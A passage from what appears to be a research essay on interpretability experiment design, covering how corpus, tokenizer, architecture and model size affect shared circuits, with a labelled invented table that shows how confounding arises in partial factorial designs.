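where C<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the models share a corpus and 0 otherwise, and T<sub>ij</sub> and D<sub>ij</sub> do the same for tokenizer and design. A varied panel makes it possible to estimate a, b and c separately and not only their sum. The 15 pairs aren't 15 independent observations, because each model appears in five of them, so the uncertainty has to be calculated from models and not from pairs. Six models are too few for reliable estimates.

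Researchers can also test each model on each type of material, as *What, Where, and How* did with two models and two programming languages. This helps describe a difference, but it can't replace variation in the training data.

### Small models and large ones

Some evidence suggests that 40 small models can be informative about the large models people use. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how well probes could recover linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from Pythia models during training. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. In *DataDecide*, the better of two corpora at 150 million parameters was also better at a billion in about 80% of cases.

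Neither result concerns circuits, and the curves' common shape may inflate the correlation, as in Trott's comparison of seeds. Very small models can also be misleading. Van der Wal and colleagues used patterns in the weights of smaller models to identify which runs of the 410-million-parameter model had gone wrong. This worked with models of 31 million parameters or more, but not with 14-million-parameter models. Some number representations, such as those from which the remainder after division by 3 can be read, appear mainly in larger or newer models.

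Model size should be another factor in the design. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that models become more alike as they become more capable, so the effect of the corpus should shrink with size. Researchers could test whether this holds for a circuit using the 14 model sizes in *DataDecide*, and then using the talkie model and its twin.

They might also save money by training only some combinations at the larger size, but this can go wrong. Suppose they trained four of the eight in the invented table, choosing them so that each value of each factor appears twice:

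| Corpus | Tokenizer | Architecture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 100,000 tokens | transformer | 84% |
| Web pages | 8,000 tokens | Mamba | 76% |
| Old books | 100,000 tokens | Mamba | 52% |
| Old books | 8,000 tokens | transformer | 72% |

The estimated main effects of corpus and architecture are correct, at 18 and 14 points. But the larger tokenizer seems to lower the score by 6 points, from 74% to 68%, when it actually raises it by 4. In these four combinations, the tokenizer effect can't be separated from the interaction between corpus and architecture. Running just these four is safe only if the full experiment at the smaller size found no large interactions and there is reason to think that none appear at the larger size.

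### Text and the world it describes

No two human corpora are completely independent, because people write about the same world. Models of modern English and of nineteenth-century Polish might both place the months on a circle because both sets of writers lived through the seasons. Their agreement would still be good evidence that the circle doesn't depend on particular documents or on the habits of one website. But it would support a claim of convergence only among models of human writing, not among models of any possible text.

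Researchers who want to make a broader claim can change the property of the text they think is responsible. For induction, they could rename people and places at each mention in ordinary documents, which would remove much of the repetition but keep most of the subject matter. For the months, changing how often their names occur together wouldn't be enough, because Karkada and colleagues found that other seasonal words restored the circle.

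A more radical option is to generate text about an invented world with ten months and no seasons. A simple program would be better for this than an existing language model, which could reintroduce the familiar patterns from its training on human text.
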